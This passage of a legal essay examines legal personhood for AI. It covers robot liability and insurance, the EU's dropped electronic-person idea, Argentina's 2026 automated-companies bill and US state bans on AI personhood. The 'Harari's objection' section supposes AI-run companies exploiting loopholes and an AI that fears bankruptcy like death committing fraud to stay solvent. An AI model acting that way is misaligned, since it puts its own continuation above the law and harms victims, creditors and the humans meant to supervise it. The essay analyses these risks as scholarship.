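A person with few assets also has less reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Suppose a delivery robot is a legal person with €100,000. Driving faster would earn it an extra €50,000 in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth year would cause an accident costing €2 million. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the extra speed loses €155,000 a year on average:

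0.9 × €50,000 − 0.1 × €2,000,000 = −€155,000

The robot cannot lose more than it owns, however, so for the robot, and for whoever takes its profits, speeding pays:

0.9 × €50,000 − 0.1 × €100,000 = +€35,000

One remedy is to require robots to hold minimum assets. In this example, speeding becomes unprofitable once the robot has more than €450,000 to lose. A victim would still have about €1.55 million in uncompensated losses, and a legislature would have to guess the right sum for each kind of robot. A European company (SE) must have capital of at least €120,000, far too little here.

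Compulsory insurance works better. An insurer that covered the whole loss and knew about the speeding would have to charge about €200,000 a year for it, against average earnings of €45,000. The robot would slow down, and any victim would be paid in full. This works only if the insurer can observe how the robot behaves and somebody pays the first premium, but it answers the objection that the defendant might own nothing. However, the same policy works just as well in the owner's name, which weakens the case for electronic persons and is why Chesterman thought such a scheme would make legal personality a formality.

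An expert group on liability convened by the Commission reached a similar conclusion in November 2019. It found no need to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing persons could and should answer for the harm those systems caused. It added that an electronic person would need its own funds, which would in effect cap liability, and that claimants would then try to get around the cap by pursuing the people behind it. Parliament had insisted in 2017 that a new law must not reduce what injured people could recover merely because the cause was not human, and limiting them to a robot's own fund would have broken that rule.

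The Commission never proposed the status. In 2022 it proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but later abandoned it. It also proposed a revised product liability directive that year, which became law in 2024. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product for which a manufacturer can be liable. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

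Parliament had dropped the idea of an electronic person before then. In a resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, it reasoned that harm from AI systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them, so there was no need to make the systems legal persons. It kept the compulsory insurance from paragraph 59, applying it to operators of high-risk systems, and proposed strict liability for those operators, with a ceiling of €2 million for death or injury.

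### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill for a new general companies law that would replace the 1972 statute. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, existing law does not provide for a company without persons, who may be humans or juridical persons represented by humans. The press soon wrote of "non-human companies", but the bill retains more human involvement than that phrase suggests.

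The draft that the Ministry of Justice signed on 28 May, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), keeps the basic structure of company law. One or more persons undertake to make contributions, and the resulting company is the juridical person. Under Article 14, a company of any type is "automated" if it pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its statutes and put the word *Automatizada* in its name. In law the AI agents are the company's equipment, not persons, members or directors, even if they make nearly all its decisions.

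On paper, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional draft keeps humans in charge of every company. One or more human or juridical persons must administer the company, and a juridical administrator must appoint a human to do the job. Administrators may use AI to make decisions, but this does not reduce their responsibility or release them from configuring and supervising the system. The draft also creates a separate type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern them through software rules, often on a blockchain. A DAO must have a human legal representative and may not administer another company.

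Suppose an automated company with assets of $100,000 runs a fleet of drones, one of which injures someone and causes $2 million in damages. Under Article 14, the company is liable with its own assets, and its members owe only the contributions they promised. The administrator is liable for fault but not as a guarantor, so an administrator who configured and supervised the system with reasonable care owes nothing. A court may disregard the company's separate personality if someone has used it to break the law or frustrate the rights of others, but the draft requires courts to use this power restrictively. Article 14 itself doesn't require insurance. Unless another law supplies a defendant or an insurer, the victim collects $100,000, as in the case of the robot.

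Under Article 5 of the draft, a company exists from the moment its founders constitute it, before any registration, which is closer to the aggregate theory of the corporation than to Marshall's "artificial being". The effects particular to each type of company, including limited liability for most types, begin only when the public registry records the company, so protection against outsiders would still come from the state.

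### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari publicly opposed the plan, and Milei answered him on 18 June. According to *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), by the Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, Harari argued that AI-run companies would be riskier than human-run ones and unusually good at finding loopholes. He also argued that an AI might behave recklessly because it cannot be sent to prison. He compared such companies to the Dutch East India Company, citing the burning of Jayakarta, on the site of modern Jakarta.

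Milei replied that legal personality gives an organisation a net worth. If AI-run companies are dangerous, he argued, identifying the assets behind them becomes more important, and a person cheated by an AI would rather have a fund to claim against than "no protection at all". He pointed out that humans also exploit loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the fraud at Enron. He added that the Dutch East India Company did its damage with sovereign powers, such as military force, that a state had delegated to it.

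The answer about the Dutch company is fair, since an automated company would have no army. The argument about net worth is weaker. Personality separates a company's assets from its owners', which helps its creditors if the owners go bankrupt, but it puts no money into the company. "No protection at all" is also the wrong comparison, because someone who ran the same AI without a company would be liable with everything they owned. An owner can also run it today through an ordinary company, and then the victim already has a net worth to claim against. Milei's argument would succeed if the law required insurance or a net worth large enough for the risk.

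Milei also thought he had found a contradiction. Harari had said that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for it would be like death, so it would have more to fear than a human executive and would stay within the law. The two claims are compatible, though. An AI that feared only bankruptcy would have good reason to obey the law while the company was solvent, but also to break it when fraud was the only way to stay solvent. Human directors of failing companies face the same temptation, but they can go to prison. The human administrators in the draft are the best answer to Harari here, provided they understand what the AI is doing.

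### The bill in the Senate

The Senate's General Legislation Committee began work on the bill on 24 June. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation and the bill's main sponsor, told the senators that a country that wanted to lead had to bring these technologies into its law, according to the Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies inspectorate, told them that the reform left the existing rules of civil and criminal liability unchanged. Those rules include strict liability for dangerous activities, which could help the drone's victim. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that the minister saw no reason to expect non-human companies to be less safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz,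 2026) lists the objections as liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

Lawyers worried most about liability. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) described the delicate point as how a court should attribute will and responsibility, and what would count as proof, when a business had no human operators. A bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also provide for automated companies, but it includes human responsibility in its title and promises safeguards for third parties.

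The government's bill then stalled until August, when the governing party revived it (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). At a hearing on 11 August, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen agreed that the 1972 law needed changing but said that this bill served only to limit business owners' liability, according to the Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit told the same hearing that the bill would maintain and strengthen controls on money laundering.

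Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, soon announced a concession. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the new wording would require a human or juridical person to take responsibility for each automated company and to be competent to control its systems. The newspaper concluded that this ruled out a company with no human participation. The draft of 28 May had already required administrators who answered for their use of AI, so the amendment may change less than the announcement implied. The amendment would help victims if the responsible person had to pay regardless of fault, but they would gain very little if a second company with no money could fill the role. The bill was still in committee according to coverage from 20 August, the latest available as of early December 2026.

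### Two different grants

The European Parliament discussed giving a new status to robots themselves, a new kind of recipient. That proposal depended on premise 3 of the argument from the state's grant, that a recipient needs no particular properties, and the open letter disputed that premise. Argentina's government does not need it. It would give an existing status to a company, as the law already does, and change only who, or what, does the company's work. The letter's objection that a robot has no humans behind it does not apply, because the company has members and administrators.

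The purposes differed as well. Parliament wanted someone to pay for damage, and the electronic person lost its appeal once insurance and strict liability seemed able to cover it. Sturzenegger wants to attract technology companies to Argentina, and compensation came up mainly in reply to critics. If a charter is an exchange, as Marshall thought, Argentina's Congress can require something in return for an automated company's limited liability, such as compulsory insurance, without deciding whether an AI could ever be a person.

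## Withholding personhood: statutes, courts and other states' companies

Argentina's government wants to allow companies run by AI systems, while four American states have passed laws since 2022 to keep AI systems themselves from becoming legal persons, a status no AI system had in any of those states. The laws do not change the rules for companies, so an AI-run company can probably still own land, make contracts and sue there.

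### Idaho and Utah

Idaho passed the first nonpersonhood statute in March 2022. It says that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted ...". The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about environmental elements and nonhuman animals. According to Liebman, who went through the hearings, Nichols said that groups were using personhood to stop people from using natural resources, and that the farming industry had come to her because it feared rights for farm animals. Asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking such rights, she said no and called the bill "proactive".

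Nichols gave three examples from elsewhere, and Liebman found all of them misleading. No court has ever ruled on the claim that an oak in Georgia owns itself. An Argentine appeal court had set aside the ruling that made an orangutan, now in Florida, a person. Nobody had proposed workers' rights for the robots in a planned Houston brothel, which the city banned.

The first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that might have included humans and corporations. Nichols returned within a week with a version that said "nonhuman animals" and preserved the status of any municipality, corporation or other entity that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. The revised version passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5.

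Utah's 2024 statute is more thorough. A governmental entity may neither "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven categories, including AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, said he had laughed when a constituent suggested the bill, but then concluded that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. The law defines personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other person under Utah law. Another section of the Utah code counts corporations as persons, so an AI system cannot have even the kind of personhood a company has. Corporations are not among the eleven categories.

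The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, sued in January 2025, arguing among other things that the law violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) described the challenge as pending in June 2026.

### From North Dakota to Kentucky

The original version of North Dakota's 2023 bill was the most consistent of these measures. It would have denied personhood, and "any right personhood entails", to corporations and governmental entities as well as to AI, animals and the environment. Taken literally, this wording could have left a new company unable to own its office. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for the state's code, which includes individuals, organisations and governments but excludes AI, animals,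 environmental elements and inanimate objects.

Liebman does not count the result as a nonpersonhood statute, although other writers do. The distinction matters in court because a definition governs how judges read "person" in legislation but does not expressly forbid them to give an AI system some right under judge-made law.

Tennessee followed the same pattern in 2026. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, which included the suicides of people attached to chatbots and the need for a line between machines and "God-created life". The original bill also defined "life" and "natural person". According to LegiList's *SB 837*, an amendment reduced it to a statement that "person" in the Tennessee code does not include AI, software, hardware or any type of machine. FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, lists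 the votes as 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, and the law firm Orrick gives 23 April 2026 as the effective date. The law may keep an AI system out of a post that a statute reserves for a "person". It will do little for people who grow attached to chatbots, because a chatbot's legal status makes no difference to them.

Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard sponsored a ban on AI personhood to make sure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", he told SAN (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should*). The state House approved the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists it as dead from 14 May.

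Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin also declare that AI systems are not sentient. The Ohio bill's sponsor based his certainty on the doctrine that only humans bear God's image. Missouri's *HB 1769* would also stop the law from recognising an AI system as anyone's spouse. Washington and South Carolina have considered bills that copy Utah's eleven categories. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in twelve states had introduced such bills by 1 September 2026, and that four had become law, including North Dakota's.

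Kentucky may be the next state to deny AI personhood. Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, is proposing to confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the target as people who use AI to commit crimes. Criminal law already treats someone who commits a crime through a tool as the offender, so the liability provision would mostly restate existing law. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

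Camuel's party is notable because the votes in Idaho and Utah were partisan, with Republicans 162 to 5 for the bans and Democrats 34 to 3 against. In Tennessee and Oklahoma, the House votes were so lopsided that many Democrats must have voted with the majority. The issue seems to have become less partisan as its focus moved from rivers and farm animals to who pays for the harm AI does.

### What a ban can do

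AI Frontiers points out that these laws mainly serve to stop judges from recognising an AI as a person. Utah's law also stops agencies and city councils from doing so. State laws cannot prevent Congress from making an AI system a person for federal purposes.

Utah's definition of a governmental entity even includes the state legislature, but an ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from repealing it. The state can therefore still choose to recognize AI persons. If it passed an act doing so in 2035, its courts would apply the newer law. A lasting ban would need a constitutional amendment, which in Utah takes two-thirds of both houses and a popular vote.

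The Regulatory Review argues that such laws close the question permanently because none of them has an expiry date. This is legally wrong, since legislatures can repeal them, but the political concern is reasonable because repeal needs a sponsor and a majority, and AI systems do not vote. The Review suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to renew the ban, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reported that the science had changed.

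The concession theory does not support the declarations about sentience, because it gives a legislature no authority over facts about minds. A state can refuse to give an AI system legal capacity, but it cannot make the system unconscious by passing a law. A bill that said only "state law will not treat AI as sentient" would be defensible as a rule for courts, though it might still be a bad rule.

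### Do the bans fit any theory?

Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah statutes fit neither of the leading theories of legal personhood. On the traditional view of Gray and Salmond, which Utah's definition closely follows, a person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Yet both states require people to give certain animals food, water and care. Liebman regards these protections as the animals' rights, which would already make those animals limited persons on this view.

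Kurki's bundle theory causes a different problem because it has no sharp border between persons and everything else. If the bans forbid every incident of personhood, they conflict with existing law, since a Utah pet can benefit from a trust. If they forbid only the complete set, they rule out almost nothing, because even a child lacks some incidents. If they forbid some number in between, that number is unknown. Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power supply but not to property, and the statutes leave this unresolved.

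Companies are the most obvious difficulty for these laws. Brooks told a Utah committee that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", although Utah has thousands of juridical persons. In Idaho, Senator Michelle Stennett asked Nichols how she could deny personhood to other non-humans while letting corporations keep it. Nichols replied only that the bill would not interfere with corporations. Liebman concludes that the laws protect human supremacy and business interests rather than any coherent idea of a person.

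A concession theorist can answer that a state need not follow a principle when it grants personhood. Legislatures gave companies personhood because it helped people to trade and invest, and they may refuse it to AI systems because they expect more harm than good. Similarly, a city can license taxis but not rickshaws without contradicting itself, because its decision doesn't depend on a view about the nature of vehicles.

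This refutes the charge of inconsistency, but the sponsors cannot easily use it, because Brooks and the Tennessee senator Pody based their arguments on human nature rather than usefulness. If personhood belongs to humans by nature, they have to explain why companies have it. If they instead treat it as a useful grant, they have to show that refusing it does some good, and the three misleading stories about a tree, an orangutan and a brothel do not show that. Maynard's argument about liability fits the concession theory better.

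The reply also does not address vagueness. A legislature may draw an arbitrary line, but judges still have to know where it is. This is a serious problem for animals, which already have legal protections. It is less serious for AI systems, which have none so far, and would become pressing only if a legislature gave them some limited right or duty without repealing the ban.

### Courts that wait for the legislature

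Even without a ban, American judges have been unwilling to create new kinds of person. In the leading New York case, *Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corporation* (1972), Robert Byrn, a law professor acting as guardian for unborn children, argued that the state's liberal abortion law deprived them of life without due process. New York's highest court ruled against him. It held that whether something should have legal personality is a question of policy, not biology, and that in most instances the legislature must answer it, subject to the constitution. Judge Adrian Burke dissented, comparing this reasoning with the defence that Nazi lawyers had offered at Nuremberg.

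The same court returned to the question in *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (2022). The group sought a writ of habeas corpus, a remedy for unlawful detention, for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The judges held, five to two, that the writ protects only humans and that arguments for extending it to animals "should be directed to the legislature". They distinguished animals from corporations, which they described as legal constructs through which humans act. The dissenters, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, replied that judges had developed the writ themselves and had used it to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

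Liebman thinks the deference is a mistake. The two legislatures he studied relied on false examples and showed little understanding of the question, so judges have no good reason to expect careful deliberation from them. He wants common-law courts to decide such claims as they decide others, by applying the common law's basic values.

Two hasty debates are weak evidence about fifty legislatures, and a badly informed legislature still has the authority to pass laws. But Liebman is right that leaving the matter to legislators is not neutral, because the claimant loses in the meantime. The concession theory does not require courts to defer to legislatures, since courts are also part of the state. His advice has little use in Idaho or Utah, where statutes leave judges no choice unless a constitutional challenge succeeds, but it could matter in the many states without a ban.

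### A company with nobody in it

An AI system might get most of the benefits of personhood without asking a judge or legislator for anything. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules:

1. A human founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
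2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal contract, that commits the company to act as a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder gives the company money or other property.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

The company would still be the legal person, but the AI system would control everything it owned.

The last step is doubtful. Under the uniform act that Idaho and many other states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the founder can remove this rule in advance, because the act does not list it among the rules that an operating agreement may not change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, rejected Bayern's reading in 2018. An operating agreement is supposed to be an agreement of the members, and it is unclear whose agreement it is once the last member has gone.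 A court could also conclude that the ninety days exist to let someone find a new member, for instance after a sole owner dies, and were never meant to allow a company to remain permanently without members.

Bayern and several co-authors later suggested that two companies could own each other, so that each would have a member. Few people would need either arrangement, because a human owner who always follows the AI system's recommendations can run much the same business through an ordinary company whose validity nobody doubts.

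Linda Halsey argued in the *Idaho Law Review* in 2024 that such companies put Idaho's ban in conflict with the state's corporate law, and that the state should repeal the ban. "Conflict" seems too strong, because Idaho denies personhood to the AI system and gives it to the company, and a court can apply both rules at once. Halsey's point is better understood as being that people can evade the ban, since they can get the main advantages of personhood by filing a form.

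This also weakens the argument from liability. Maynard wants to prevent businesses from blaming the AI, but a business can already limit what it pays by putting a risky AI system into a subsidiary with few assets.

### An AI-run company sues in Idaho

Suppose Argentina enacts its bill, and an automated company formed there sells soil sensors to an Idaho potato farm for $80,000. AI agents negotiate the sale, arrange delivery and recommend a lawsuit when the farm does not pay. The farm asks the Idaho court to dismiss the claim, arguing that the real claimant is an AI. It points out that the legislature put the ban on AI personhood in the chapter of the Idaho Code on parties to civil actions.

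The company should win this argument. It has members and a human administrator, and it owns the claim under Argentine law. The court grants the agents nothing by hearing the case, and they are in the same position as any other seller's software. Idaho's business code generally leaves a foreign company's internal affairs to the law of the place where the company was formed. Idaho's saving clause mentions only entities recognised before July 2022, but that date should not help the farm. The clause must refer to kinds of entity, or it would leave out every Idaho corporation formed since.

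The result is less certain if the company has no human members or administrators. A concession theorist would still say that the claimant is the company, because a foreign state created it. The aggregate theory and the description of corporations in *Breheny* would both help the farm, which could argue that without members only the AI system is left. If the foreign state had made the AI system itself a person, as the European Parliament once imagined, the Idaho ban would apply directly.

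If a court refused to hear the company, the farm would keep the sensors without paying. If the company's drone injured someone in Idaho, the same refusal might deprive the victim of the only defendant that clearly had assets.

American law has long left states much of the decision about whether to recognize companies formed elsewhere. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), a Georgia bank had bought bills of exchange in Alabama, and Joseph Earle refused to pay, arguing that a Georgia corporation could not make contracts there. Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed that a corporation "must dwell in the place of its creation" and has no right to legal existence outside that state. But he held that it may act through agents in another state with that state's consent, and that courts should presume consent, out of comity between states, unless the state has shown otherwise. Alabama had not, so the bank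 won. Idaho could rebut that presumption by passing a law against companies with no human members. Its present ban mentions only AI, which is probably not enough.

The federal Constitution now limits such refusals. In *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), a Mississippi farmer avoided a Tennessee company's claim because the company had not registered in Mississippi. The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that the failure to register did not allow Mississippi to close its courts to a claim on a contract made in interstate commerce. Idaho would have some room to distinguish the case, which concerned registration rather than the nature of the claimant.

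EU member states have much less freedom. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple formed a British company with £100 of capital, purely to avoid Denmark's much higher minimum, and then tried to open a branch in Denmark. The Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register the branch, though it could still act against actual fraud. *Überseering* (2002) is closer to the Idaho example. A Dutch company sued a German builder over defective work in Düsseldorf, and the German courts held that the company could not sue because its centre of management had moved to Germany and it had not reincorporated there. The Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to recognise the legal capacity the company had under Dutch law.

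If one member state allowed AI-run companies, the other twenty-six would therefore probably have to let them sue, whatever their own legislatures had decided about AI. They could still try to justify narrower rules that protect creditors or the public. An Argentine company could not rely on these cases, which protect only companies formed under a member state's law and based in the Union. The Court has not decided whether a company with no human members would qualify.
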